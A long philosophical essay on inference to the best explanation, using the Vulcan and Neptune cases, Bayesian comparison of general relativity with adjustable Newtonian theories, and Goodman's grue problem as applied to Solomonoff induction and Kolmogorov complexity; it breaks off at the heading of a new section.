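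1. Le Verrier could compare only the explanations that somebody had proposed.
2. An unseen planet was the best of these.
3. He had no good reason to think that the true explanation was among them.

Therefore, he had no good reason to believe in the unseen planet.

The argument applies even if Le Verrier compared the proposals perfectly. Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, likens someone who believes the best available explanation to someone who expects Jones to win at the Olympics, knowing only that no one in Britain runs a faster mile. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, which van Fraassen co-wrote, state the premise that such a believer needs, which is that no explanation people have failed to think of is as good as the best one they have. The premise was true for Uranus but false for Mercury, and Le Verrier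 could not have discovered this by comparing the explanations he had. His success with Neptune gave him more reason to be confident about Mercury.

Many decisions also require more than a comparison. Lipton points out that a doctor considering a drug with serious side effects has to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is more likely to work than the other drugs. Similarly, a scientist choosing between developing the best available theory and looking for a better one has to know how likely that theory is to be true. An astronomer in the 1870s faced this choice when deciding whether to sail to another eclipse in search of Vulcan.

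The philosopher Jonah Schupbach considers the objection misguided, because any form of reasoning can produce a false conclusion from bad inputs. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* answers that the premises of the inference can all be true. Mercury's perihelion did advance farther than predicted, and an unseen planet was the best explanation available, yet there was no such planet. A valid deduction never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and a good inductive argument should at least make its conclusion probable.

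### Does good judgement require true beliefs?

Lipton himself replied that a scientist can always compare a hypothesis with its denial. Either there is a planet inside Mercury's orbit or there isn't, so anyone who can rank the two reliably knows which to believe. Dellsén objects that a bare denial usually explains nothing. "There is no such planet" doesn't explain the 43 arcseconds, so a person who ranks hypotheses by how well they explain the evidence will prefer Vulcan, and will prefer almost any explanation to its denial. Lipton also suggested reaching the verdict indirectly, by showing that some more specific hypothesis beats the denial. But "there is a planet that circles the Sun every twenty days" is no easier to compare with "there is no planet" than the original claim was. Astronomers eventually settled whether Vulcan exists by searching for it.

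His other reply goes deeper. Scientists judge new theories with the help of theories they already accept, which affect how they read their instruments and what they find plausible. Dellsén sets the argument out in steps, which amount to this:

1. Scientists rank theories reliably, as van Fraassen's objection allows.
2. They could not do so unless their background theories were largely or approximately true.
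3. Those background theories were themselves the winners of earlier rankings, so scientists must often have thought of approximately true theories.

Therefore, scientists tend to think of approximately true theories and, contrary to the objection, have reason to expect that they will.

Lipton imagines two isolated communities that are equally careful in weighing evidence. One has been lucky enough to think of true theories in the past, and the other has thought only of wildly false ones. They will not be equally good at judging the next theory. He concludes that reliable judgement depends on having true beliefs.

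Dellsén replies that "reliable" has two meanings here. In the first sense, scientists are reliable if they rank theories according to the evidence they have. Le Verrier was reliable in this sense, but people can weigh misleading evidence correctly and still hold false background beliefs. In the second sense, scientists are reliable if they rank the theory closer to the truth higher. Only this sense requires true background beliefs, but van Fraassen never granted that scientists are reliable in this sense, and evidence alone would not make them so. Dellsén adds that an opponent of inference to the best explanation need not agree that scientists used it to arrive at their background theories.

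The Mercury case weakens Lipton's argument even without this distinction. The astronomers' background theory was an excellent approximation. Newton's gravity had led Galle to Neptune and, together with the known motion of the Earth's axis, accounted for more than 99 per cent of the advance of Mercury's perihelion. But the astronomers were trying to explain the small part that the approximation left out, so their approximately true beliefs did not stop them from inventing Vulcan. Lipton accepts that scientists sometimes fail to come up with anything near the truth, and denies only that they could always fail. That is plausible, but Le Verrier could not have used it to work out whether Mercury was one of the failures.

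The philosopher Stathis Psillos made the related claim in 1996 that scientists' background knowledge can rule out enough explanations that the truth is likely to be among the few left. This happened with Uranus, but the same knowledge led astronomers to explain Mercury's orbit by unseen matter or small corrections to Newton's law rather than by the nature of space and time.

### Changing the rule

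Other philosophers accept van Fraassen's point and amend the rule. Alan Musgrave proposed in 1988 that the best explanation must also be satisfactory. Dellsén objects that nobody has said what makes an explanation satisfactory, and Vulcan would probably have met any standard of the day, since Neptune was the model of a satisfactory explanation. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, finds the replies of Lipton and Psillos unconvincing but also rejects van Fraassen's argument, because an explanation's justification does not come from comparing it with rivals. On this view, Vulcan should be judged on its own evidence, which was a doctor's report of an object far too light to account for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

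In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) proposes a version of the rule that requires a person to have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before inferring the best, so the inference comes fairly late in an inquiry. Le Verrier would have had to wait, since astronomers had hardly begun to examine rings of matter or the shape of the Sun. By 1900 they had good evidence against most of the proposals and would have had little reason to believe any of them. Davey's condition therefore protects against a false belief in Vulcan, but it doesn't supply general relativity, which was not easily available in 1859.

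Dellsén prefers a weaker conclusion, that we should adopt the best available explanation as a working hypothesis and organise further research around it without yet believing it. This would have been reasonable for both planets. Galle used the Neptune hypothesis to decide where to point his telescope. The Vulcan hypothesis led astronomers to watch the face of the Sun, and the sky beside it during eclipses, and their failure to find the planet was worth knowing. But the weaker inference doesn't justify belief even when the hypothesis is true, so on this view astronomers weren't justified in believing in Neptune until Galle observed it.

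### Stanford's argument from history

Van Fraassen's objection says only that the truth might be missing from the list. P. Kyle Stanford argued in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that it usually is, at least for theories about the hidden workings of nature:

1. Past scientists repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of radically different alternatives that the same evidence supported equally well.
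2. Present scientists are no better at thinking of all the serious alternatives.

Therefore, there are probably such alternatives to most of today's successful theories about things nobody can observe.

Stanford's main evidence is the history of heredity, where Darwin, Galton and Weismann each defended a mistaken mechanism. Weismann supposed that an embryo's dividing cells share out its hereditary material, so that each ends up with only the part it needs. None of the three conceived of gene regulation, in which nearly every cell keeps the full set of genes and uses only some of them. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) describes Stanford as shifting attention from theories to theorists. His argument can hold even if today's theories are far better than Weismann's, because it requires only that today's theorists, like Weismann, cannot survey every alternative.

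Three cases from one field are a narrow basis for a claim about all of science. Mercury adds a case from physics, the field where past success had been greatest. In 1859 nobody had thought of general relativity, although everything astronomers had observed by then supported it at least as well as it supported Newton's theory.

Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, concedes that Stanford is right about some theories and tries to say which. He asks when a failure to find a serious rival is evidence that none exists. Let a be the probability, before anyone counts the failed search, that a theory has no such rival. Let f be the probability that scientists would have found a rival if there were one. Then

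P(no rival exists | none found) = 1 / [1 + (1 − f)(1/a − 1)].

Suppose that a is 50 per cent. If scientists would have had only a 10 per cent chance of finding a rival if one existed, their failure to find one raises the probability that there is none to 53 per cent. If they would have had a 90 per cent chance, it rises to 91 per cent. Someone who shares Stanford's pessimism might start with a at 10 per cent, and then even a 90 per cent chance of discovery raises the probability only to 53 per cent. The dispute is therefore about how thorough the search has been as well as about the history of failure. Dellsén argues that f depends on social and historical facts, such as how long scientists have accepted a theory and how their community is organised.

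This works well for Vulcan. In January 1860 the hypothesis was a few months old and few people had tried to find an alternative, so the absence of a better one meant little. It works less well for Newton's theory if one goes by age. The theory dated from 1687, and some of Europe's best mathematicians had spent their careers applying it. But they were not trying to replace it, and they lacked the mathematics to formulate Einstein's theory. Bernhard Riemann first lectured on the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and the lecture did not appear in print until 1868. To estimate f, one has to know whether anybody was looking for a rival theory and could have formulated it, which is hard to judge at the time.

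### Why an adjustable theory gains less from a good fit

General relativity and a suitably adjusted Newtonian theory can both account for Mercury's excess. Jefferys and Berger use Bayes' rule to show why the excess still favours general relativity, and they introduce the idea with a coin. A friend known for practical jokes tosses a coin five times and gets heads every time. The probability of this is 1 if the coin has two heads and 1/32 if it is fair. The result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of a two-headed coin by 32, though a fair coin could also have produced it. The two-headed hypothesis gains this much because a single tail would have refuted it.

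For Mercury, they weigh the evidence as it stood in the early 1920s. They use figures from Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer at Columbia University who opposed relativity and still believed in rings of matter. Poor gave the excess as 41.6 arcseconds a century, with an uncertainty that they convert to a standard deviation of 2.0. He reported Einstein's prediction as 42.9. If that prediction is right and errors follow a bell curve, the probability density at 41.6 is about 0.16, or roughly a 16 per cent chance per arcsecond near that value.

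A Newtonian theory with an adjustable quantity makes no definite prediction, so they have to decide how to spread its probability over the possible values. They centre a bell curve on zero, because Newton's theory was well established and small departures from it were more credible than large ones. They give the curve a standard deviation of 50, because an effect as large as 100 arcseconds would also have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. After allowing for errors of measurement, the density at the observed value of 41.6 is about 0.0056. The density under general relativity, 0.16, is 28.6 times as large, so the observation multiplies the odds in favour of general relativity by 28.6. Statisticians call this number the Bayes factor.

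A Newtonian theory set to give exactly 41.6 would fit slightly better than Einstein's, with a density of 0.20. But nobody had a reason to choose 41.6 before measuring it. The adjustable theory spread its probability over values from roughly −100 to 100, so most of it went to values that don't match Mercury's motion. Repeating the calculation for other values that Poor might have reported shows how strongly a different measurement could have counted against Einstein's theory.

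| Observed excess (arcseconds a century) | Density under general relativity | Density under the adjustable theory | Odds from the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.0005 | 0.0062 | 12 to 1 for the adjustable theory |
| 38 | 0.0099 | 0.0060 | 1.7 to 1 for general relativity |
| 41.6 (Poor's figure) | 0.16 | 0.0056 | 28.6 to 1 for general relativity |
| 42.9 | 0.20 | 0.0055 | 36 to 1 for general relativity |

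The adjustable theory's density barely changes from row to row, so the odds shift almost entirely because the density under general relativity changes.

The standard deviation of 50 looks arbitrary, and Jefferys and Berger check how much the result depends on it. No width brings the Bayes factor below 27.76, because a much narrower curve leaves 41.6 far out in its tail and a much wider one spreads the probability more thinly. For any distribution that is symmetrical about zero and falls away from it, the factor is still at least 15. The result does depend on the assumption that the adjustable theory gave no special reason to expect values near 42. If astronomers had weighed a ring of matter by some other method and found that it should add about 42 arcseconds, the ring theory would also have made a sharp prediction and incurred no such penalty.

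This calculation penalizes a theory according to how widely it spreads its predictions, not by counting parameters as the formula for BIC does. The two authors call general relativity the simpler theory in this sense, although few of its readers found it easy to understand.

A Bayes factor must also be multiplied by the odds a person held beforehand. An astronomer who gave general relativity odds of 1 to 1,000 against the adjustable theory would raise them only to about 1 to 35 after seeing Poor's figure. The factor compares only two theories, so it cannot rule out a third. In 1898 the German schoolteacher Paul Gerber had derived the same formula for Mercury as Einstein later did, by assuming that gravity travels at the speed of light. Physicists found his derivation faulty, but the observed excess alone could not favor Einstein's theory over his.

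Philosophers have also asked how the excess could support general relativity when astronomers had known about it for more than fifty years. Evidence that someone is already certain of should not change how probable they think a theory is. The philosopher Colin Howson argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can handle such old evidence. Jefferys and Berger avoid the problem by asking what each theory would have led someone to expect before seeing the figure. That is fair to Einstein's theory because it had no adjustable quantity that he could have set to match the figure.

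### If an astronomer of 1860 had read general relativity

Suppose someone had handed Le Verrier the finished theory of general relativity in January 1860, without saying where it came from. Almost everything he could judge by reading it would have counted against it. Its ten linked equations use a geometry he had never learned. Under the theory, gravity is not a force, and clocks run slower near the Sun. Accepting it would have meant giving up the most successful theory in science over a discrepancy of 38 arcseconds a century, when adding one planet would explain the discrepancy, as it had for Uranus. The theory would have scored badly on cognitive ease and on plausibility. Its lack of adjustable quantities was a point in its favour, but he would have had to understand the theory fairly well to be sure that none was hidden.

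He could have checked its result for Mercury by arithmetic. The theory gives the extra advance in each orbit, in radians, as

6π(v/c)² / (1 − e²),

where e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle, c is the speed of light, and v is the speed the planet would have on a circular orbit of the same size. Astronomers already knew the Earth's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, from the small yearly shift it causes in the apparent positions of stars. For Mercury this makes v/c about 1.59 × 10⁻⁴, and e is 0.206. The result is about 0.103 arcseconds per orbit, or roughly 43 a century over 415 orbits.

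That is 5 more than Le Verrier had measured. Under Jefferys and Berger's assumptions, including their error of 2.0, an observed excess of 38 would have favoured general relativity by less than 2 to 1, so he could reasonably have called the match poor.

Astronomers in 1860 could not have tested most of the theory's other predictions. The same formula gives a perihelion advance of about 9 arcseconds a century for Venus and about 4 for the Earth, but Venus's orbit is so nearly circular that its perihelion is hard to locate. Starlight passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds. The photographic plates used during the eclipse of July 1860 were too slow to capture the faint stars around the Sun, and British astronomers first measured the bending in 1919. The slowing of clocks should make sunlight redder by about two parts in a million, far too little for instruments of 1860 to detect.

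Searching for Vulcan was a more practical test. If general relativity is true, it already accounts for the excess, so adding a planet heavy enough to cause the excess by itself would produce roughly twice what astronomers observed. Finding such a planet would therefore have refuted the theory. Astronomers in 1860 had the telescopes to look, but the answer would have taken decades. Two experienced American observers reported seeing Vulcan during the eclipse of 1878, and the matter stayed open until astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California photographed the sky around the Sun at eclipses between 1901 and 1908 and found nothing large enough. The test on Mercury itself would have improved sooner, because Newcomb remeasured the excess in 1882 and got 43 arcseconds per century, the figure general relativity predicts.

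## Solomonoff induction and "grue": simplicity relative to a language

Le Verrier would have found general relativity complicated partly because he had never learned its geometry. A physicist who knows that geometry can write the theory's central equation on one line. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even the simplicity of a claim as plain as "all emeralds are green" depends on the language used to state it.

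Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a cut-off date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit the observations perfectly. They disagree about an emerald first dug up in 2031, which will be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

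Goodman argued that "grue" is more complicated than "green" only if you start with a language that has "green" and "blue" as basic words. In that language, the definition of "grue" mentions a date. He paired "grue" with a second word, "bleen". A thing is "bleen" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

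| Colour of emeralds first examined after 2029 | In English | In the grue speaker's language |
|---|---|---|
| Green | "All emeralds are green" | "Emeralds examined before 2030 are grue, and the rest are bleen" |
| Blue | "Emeralds examined before 2030 are green, and the rest are blue" | "All emeralds are grue" |

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares this to a programming language with a built-in function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy instead of multiplication. A programmer could still multiply, because xy = [F(x, y) − F(x, 0) − F(0, y)] / 2. But she would think of F as simple and multiplication as an odd thing to build from it.

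Waiting to see whether emeralds change color helps only a little. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) uses a version of the puzzle in which grue things turn from green to blue in 2020. That year has passed and emeralds are still green, but anyone can restate the hypothesis with a later date.

### Entrenchment and natural properties

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have often used "green" in successful predictions and almost never used "grue", so they should extend "green" to new cases. This describes what careful people do, but it makes good reasoning depend on the history of a language. If our ancestors had used "grue" instead, by the same rule we should expect blue emeralds in 2031. The rule also works against new concepts, even though Goodman let a new term inherit some entrenchment from older, related ones. In 1860, for example, "planet" was far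 better entrenched than "curvature of space and time".

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, holds that the statements we may extend to new cases are the models that scientists call the state of the art. This fits scientific practice, but if scientists choose those models partly for their simplicity, we still need to say which vocabulary to measure simplicity in.

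Other philosophers appeal to natural properties. David Lewis argued in 1983 that only some properties, the natural ones, mark real similarities between things. On this view, green things resemble one another, while grue things are a mixture of green and blue ones. But someone has to know which properties are natural before relying on them, and a grue speaker will say that grue things resemble one another in being grue. Green is not even a very good candidate for a natural property, since it groups together different kinds of light that look alike to human eyes.

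W. V. Quine suggested in 1969 that natural selection explains why we group things in useful ways, because animals that grouped things badly tended to die young. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use a toy model to show what this argument leaves out. In an infinite population, each creature is born with a fixed rule that turns any whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. Each day, nature presents one number, and only the creatures whose rule returns the same number survive. After tests with 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has a perfect record. But if the original population contained every possible rule in equal shares, only one survivor in 19 will pass the next test, which is no better than chance. Selection produces creatures that predict well only if the right kind of rule was already common at the start, perhaps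 because simple biological mechanisms arise more often than complicated ones. The past success of a species, like that of a word, therefore can't justify the bias that was there at the start.

### Weighing every program

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a general method of prediction that starts from computer programs instead of English sentences.

1. Write the observations as a string of digits, such as 1 for each green emerald and 0 for each blue one.
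2. Choose a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program written for any other computer once someone supplies a translator.
3. Take every program whose output begins with the observed string. Each of these programs is a hypothesis about how the string was produced and how it will continue.
4. Give each program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so that every extra bit halves the weight.
5. Predict the next digit by adding up the weights of the programs that print 1 next and comparing the total with that of the programs that print 0.

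Suppose that only three programs fit the observations: one of 10 bits that prints 1 next, and two of 12 and 13 bits that print 0. Their weights are 1/1,024, 1/4,096 and 1/8,192, in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1. The probability that the next digit is 1 is therefore 8/11, or about 73 per cent. Because the method counts every program that fits, many longer programs that make the same prediction can together outweigh the shortest one.

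The weight 2⁻ⁿ is the chance of producing a particular n-bit program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) explains a difficulty Solomonoff had with the sum of these weights. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if every string counted as a program, each length would contribute a total weight of 1 and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The solution, from the 1970s, is to require that no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. The weights then add up to at most 1.

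On an ordinary computer, this method favours the hypothesis that emeralds are green. "Print 1 forever" is a shorter program than "print 1 until emerald number N, then print 0", because the second has to state N. If stating N and the switch takes 20 more bits, the odds in favour of the green hypothesis are about a million to 1. This improves on saying that "grue" sounds odd, because it measures how much the date adds to the program's length. But it assumes a computer on which the switch takes extra bits. A grue speaker would build one whose basic instruction prints 1 before emerald N and 0 after it, and the green hypothesis would then need extra bits to cancel the switch.

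*Law without law* (2017) puts a similar puzzle in mathematical form. It compares a test of whether the latest digit in an observer's record is 1 with a second test that gives the same answer until the record is longer than N digits, and the opposite answer after that. The paper's solution is that its theorem about such tests applies only when the record is long enough, so it doesn't help an observer who must bet before digit N.

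### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Solomonoff and the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s. Bédard gives the example of the first ten billion digits of π. Sending them one by one takes about 40 billion bits, at four bits a digit. A short program can compute the same digits from a formula, so their complexity is low even though they look random.

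Most strings can't be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so these programs can produce fewer than one in a thousand of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, someone could use it to write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first with a complexity above 1,100 bits. If the fixed instructions take 1,000 bits and the number 1,100 takes another 21, the whole program has 1,021 bits. But it would print a string that no program of 1,100 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. So a person can show that an explanation is short by writing it down, but has no general method for ruling out a shorter, unconceived alternative.

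The value of K(x) depends on the machine. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two suitable universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

To prove this, suppose a translator that lets U run V's programs takes 5,000 bits. Putting it in front of V's shortest program for a string gives a program that prints the string on U, so the string's complexity on U is at most 5,000 bits more than its complexity on V. The same argument works in the other direction with a translator that lets V run U's programs. The constant c is the length of the longer translator, so it doesn't depend on x. Bédard applies this to the programming languages Lisp and Python, and notes that the constant may be large but stops mattering for long enough strings.

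A difference of 5,000 bits is negligible for a string with a complexity of a billion bits, but it could easily reverse a person's choice between a hypothesis of 20 bits and one of 30. Someone could also reverse the choice deliberately. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to change an ordinary machine so that one very short input makes it run a long program of your choice. The new machine is still universal, but that program's output now has a very low complexity.

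Most researchers would call this cheating. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) suggests considering only "reasonable" languages, which have no built-in instruction for the particular object being described. It argues that the choice among these languages should make little difference. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) proposes assembly language, the basic instructions of a processor, as a fairly unbiased standard. These rules are sensible for programmers who already agree about which instructions are artificial, but a grue speaker would find "green" just as artificial as we find "grue". *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) points out that choosing the simplest machine would be circular, because people would already need a measure of simplicity to make that choice. If they choose the machine by some other principle, that principle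 matters at least as much as Occam's razor.

### Two reasoners with opposite preferences

Suppose Maria and Tom both use Solomonoff's weights, but with different languages. In Maria's language, hypothesis A takes 20 bits and hypothesis B takes 30. In Tom's language, A takes 30 and B takes 20. Before seeing any evidence, Maria's odds in favour of A are

2⁻²⁰ / 2⁻³⁰ = 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1.

Tom's odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of B. Each of them correctly reports that the hypothesis they prefer is simpler.

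Now suppose they share a series of independent observations, each twice as probable under B as under A. By Bayes' rule, every observation doubles the odds in favour of B for both of them.

| Observations so far | Maria's odds | Tom's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 for A | 1,024 to 1 for B |
| 5 | 32 to 1 for A | 32,768 to 1 for B |
| 10 | Even | About 1 million to 1 for B |
| 17 | 128 to 1 for B | About 134 million to 1 for B |
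| 20 | 1,024 to 1 for B | About 1.07 billion to 1 for B |

If A and B are the only possibilities, Maria reaches even odds after ten observations and is more than 99 per cent confident of B after 17. If the evidence had favoured A instead, Tom would have needed the same number of observations to change his mind. Their odds always differ by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, but this matters less as both become nearly certain of the same hypothesis.

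Maria and Tom's disagreement therefore ends fairly soon if A and B make different predictions about what they can observe. But if A is "all emeralds are green" and B is "all emeralds are grue", both make the same predictions about emeralds examined before 2030, so Maria and Tom could examine a million emeralds before then without changing their odds.

Real languages can differ by much more than ten bits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if no hypothesis differs in length by more than c bits between two machines, switching machines changes the prior probability of any hypothesis by a factor of at most 4ᶜ. The same limit applies to the odds between two hypotheses, and with c = 10, Maria and Tom are exactly at the limit. A 1,000-bit translator is only as long as 125 characters of text, but it allows a factor of 4¹⁰⁰⁰, which has more than 600 digits.

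### Putnam's diagonal argument

Another problem with Solomonoff's method, apart from the choice of machine, is that no computer can carry it out. Sterkenburg traces this to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam showed that no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

For any program that gives probabilities for the next digit of a binary sequence, we can build a computable sequence in which the program never gives more than 50 per cent to the digit that actually comes next, however much of the sequence it has already seen. At each step, we run the program on the sequence so far and add whichever digit it rates less likely, or 0 if the two are equal. If it gives 80 per cent to 1, for example, we add 0. The resulting sequence is computable because the prediction program and the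 rule for choosing digits are both computable.

Solomonoff's method learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it can't be computable. The practical obstacle is that some programs run forever without printing another digit, and no general method can identify all of them. A computer can estimate the weighted sum by running more programs for longer. Its estimates of the next digit's probability converge to the method's exact value, but they may rise and fall as they do, and the user never knows how close they are.

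Sterkenburg argues that this makes the method less useful as an ideal than its supporters think. The user has to stop at some point and make a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and there is a computable sequence on which it fails. If no computable rule decides, nobody can program the procedure. He adds that any ordinary prediction method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's method for some choice of universal machine, so advice to "approximate Solomonoff" doesn't rule out any of them.

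### What the guarantee depends on

Sterkenburg's second criticism concerns the invariance theorem. For any two fixed universal machines, the difference in complexity per digit shrinks to zero as sequences get longer. But for a given sequence, the ratio between the probabilities that two machines assign to it can be anything, depending on which machines are chosen. An evaluator with a finite set of observations is in this second situation. Sterkenburg also notes that, even when the two machines are fixed, their predictions never converge on some sequences.

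He also questions whether simplicity has anything to do with the method's success. Suppose the weighted sum gives some predictor the weight w. The probability that the sum assigns to any sequence is then at least w times the probability that this predictor assigns, because the predictor is one of the terms being added. Mathematicians call this property dominance. If we score a forecast by the number of bits of surprise, −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, then

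total surprise of the sum ≤ total surprise of the predictor + log₂(1/w).

If Maria gives A a weight of 2⁻²⁰, her total surprise can never be more than 20 bits greater than that of someone who believed A from the start. This limit holds however many digits she sees, so her average extra surprise per digit falls towards zero. For Tom, who gives A a weight of 2⁻³⁰, the limit is 30 bits.

This derivation requires only that w is greater than zero, and it doesn't use the length of a program. If Maria had assigned her weights at random, keeping each one positive and their sum no more than 1, she would have a guarantee of the same form with different constants. Sterkenburg therefore concludes that dominance explains why the method learns, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. The same is true of the Occam learning guarantee.

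Any reasoner must prefer short programs in a limited sense. If the weights of infinitely many hypotheses add up to at most 1, no more than a thousand of them can have a weight of 1/1,000 or above. So whatever language Maria uses, all programs beyond some length must get very little weight. But this doesn't determine whether a 20-bit program should get more weight than a 30-bit one, and Tom's weights meet the same requirement.

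### Trusting only what every machine agrees on

One response is to ignore any conclusion that depends on the choice of machine. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate a theory in which Solomonoff's probabilities govern what a person experiences next, so the choice of machine could change the theory's physical predictions. Under the theory's rule, only claims that hold for every universal machine count, and the machine must stay the same as more digits arrive.

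To show that these claims are not empty, they compare a fair coin with one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time. A run of 1,000 heads is about 400 million times as likely with the biased coin, and the ratio keeps growing as the run gets longer. By contrast, the ratio between the probabilities that two universal machines assign to a sequence stays within fixed limits however long the sequence is. They conclude that the choice of machine becomes insignificant for long sequences, and compare this to calculations in physics that work when some quantity is small, although nobody has defined exactly how small.

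This position is consistent and doesn't conflict with Sterkenburg's mathematics. If Maria and Tom see enough evidence that distinguishes A from B, they will agree, whatever their languages. But the rule can't settle the choice between A and B today, because A is simpler on one of their machines and B is simpler on the other. No fixed number of observations is enough for every machine either, because someone can always design a machine that needs more.

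### Averaging over machines

Another response, from Young (2026) in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, is to give each universal machine a weight and average their predictions. If Maria and Tom give each of their languages half the weight, the odds between A and B become even. If they give Maria's language 90 per cent, the odds are about 9 to 1 in favour of A. They no longer have to agree on one language, but they still have to agree on how much weight each language deserves.

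Young proves that, in general, averaging over universal machines produces the same set of predictors as Solomonoff's method does with single machines. He acknowledges that the new method depends on the weights given to the machines just as the old one depended on the choice of machine.

Averaging still has practical advantages. With equal weights, it adds at most one bit to the total surprise Maria would have had using her own language, and the same is true for Tom. This small increase protects them from relying entirely on the worse language. The weights also shift towards the machines that predicted earlier data well. But before 2030 this can't help them choose between the two languages for emeralds, because both have identical records of predictions.

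Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland give up the search for a neutral language. Any set of prior probabilities can be turned into a code that gives the most probable hypotheses the shortest descriptions, so they call simplicity "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have". They replace simplicity with accessibility, which depends on how much a person has to specify given everything she already has. Someone with no copy of *Hamlet* has to write out the full text to specify the play. Someone with decompression software needs only a compressed file, someone with an internet connection needs only a download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title.

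Ebtekar and colleagues use the term "information vantage point" for all the information a reasoner can draw on. They prove that when Solomonoff's method has access to all of this information, another predictor can do much better only if its code contains information about the data that the reasoner lacks. If she knows several programming languages, her vantage point includes them all, and she needs only a few bits to specify which one she is using.

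This explains why people don't have to treat every possible language equally, but it makes the result depend on who is reasoning. A community that had always used "grue" would have the word as part of its vantage point. Similarly, general relativity was far less accessible to Le Verrier in 1860 than to Einstein in 1915.

### Thor and the equations of electromagnetism

In his 2007 essay *Occam's Razor*, the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses lightning to explain why program length and ordinary impressions of simplicity can differ. He compares the explanation that an angry god, Thor, throws the lightning with one based on Maxwell's equations, which describe electric and magnetic fields. "Thor is angry" is a short English sentence that a child can understand, while Maxwell's equations look long and difficult to someone who hasn't spent years studying mathematics.

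Measured by program length, Maxwell's equations are simpler than Thor. A programmer can simulate the equations on a grid in a few dozen lines. To simulate Thor, she would have to program a mind that can perceive, remember, take offence and decide whom to punish, which nobody could do in a few dozen lines. The sentence about Thor seems simple because human brains already have the machinery for understanding anger, so a speaker can invoke it with one word. In this respect, a human listener is like the specially built machine that runs a long program when given a very short input.

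The example shows that a short sentence can describe something very complex, but it doesn't settle which language is right. Yudkowsky measures both explanations by the length of a program for an ordinary computer. Someone who treated "person" as a basic instruction could reply that people are part of the world anyway, so the description of one has already been counted. The comparison also slightly favors physics, because Maxwell's equations don't explain by themselves how storm clouds become charged or how air begins to conduct electricity. A full simulation of a thunderstorm would need a much longer program, though probably still a shorter one than a mind would need.

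People also had better evidence for the electrical explanation than its program length. In May 1752 experimenters in France followed Benjamin Franklin's suggestion and drew sparks from a tall iron rod under a thundercloud. Franklin had expected the sparks because of the electrical hypothesis, while "Thor is angry" gave no reason to expect them. Anyone could see the sparks without knowing any mathematics, and Maxwell didn't publish his equations until more than a century later.

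### When the explanation comes in an unfamiliar language

A person who hears an explanation from a more capable system may be in the position of someone hearing about Maxwell's equations for the first time. If the system has better concepts, an explanation that is short in its language can be very long in hers. She is then right that the explanation is complicated in her language, but that is no evidence against it. She also can't simply defer to the system's language, because a vocabulary, like the specially built machine, can make almost any chosen hypothesis short, and she can't tell from the outside whether a concept is like "electric field" or like "grue".

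She can learn something by asking for the definitions in her own language and counting their length as part of the explanation. Suppose defining a new concept takes 500 bits, and using it shortens the descriptions of 20 separate phenomena by 50 bits each. The descriptions shrink by 1,000 bits in total, so the concept saves 500 bits overall. Defining "grue" in English adds length without shortening any descriptions. A grue speaker would find the same of "green", so the test isn't neutral between languages, but the definition is counted only once, so its length matters less as the number of phenomena grows. The system should also fix its vocabulary before seeing the data, for the same reason that scientists should fix their families of curves beforehand.

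This test assumes that she can read the definitions and follow how they apply. The explanation may be too long to check in a lifetime if it is written out in her language. Whether she could learn the new concept well enough to use it directly is a separate question.

She may do better to ask where the explanation and its rivals make different predictions, and to have those predictions stated in terms that don't depend on either vocabulary. In 2031 a jeweller could lay a newly mined emerald beside one that a museum has owned for a century. The two stones will match if all emeralds are green but not if all emeralds are grue, and a jeweller who speaks either language can see whether they match.

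## How people rate simple and complex explanations in experiments

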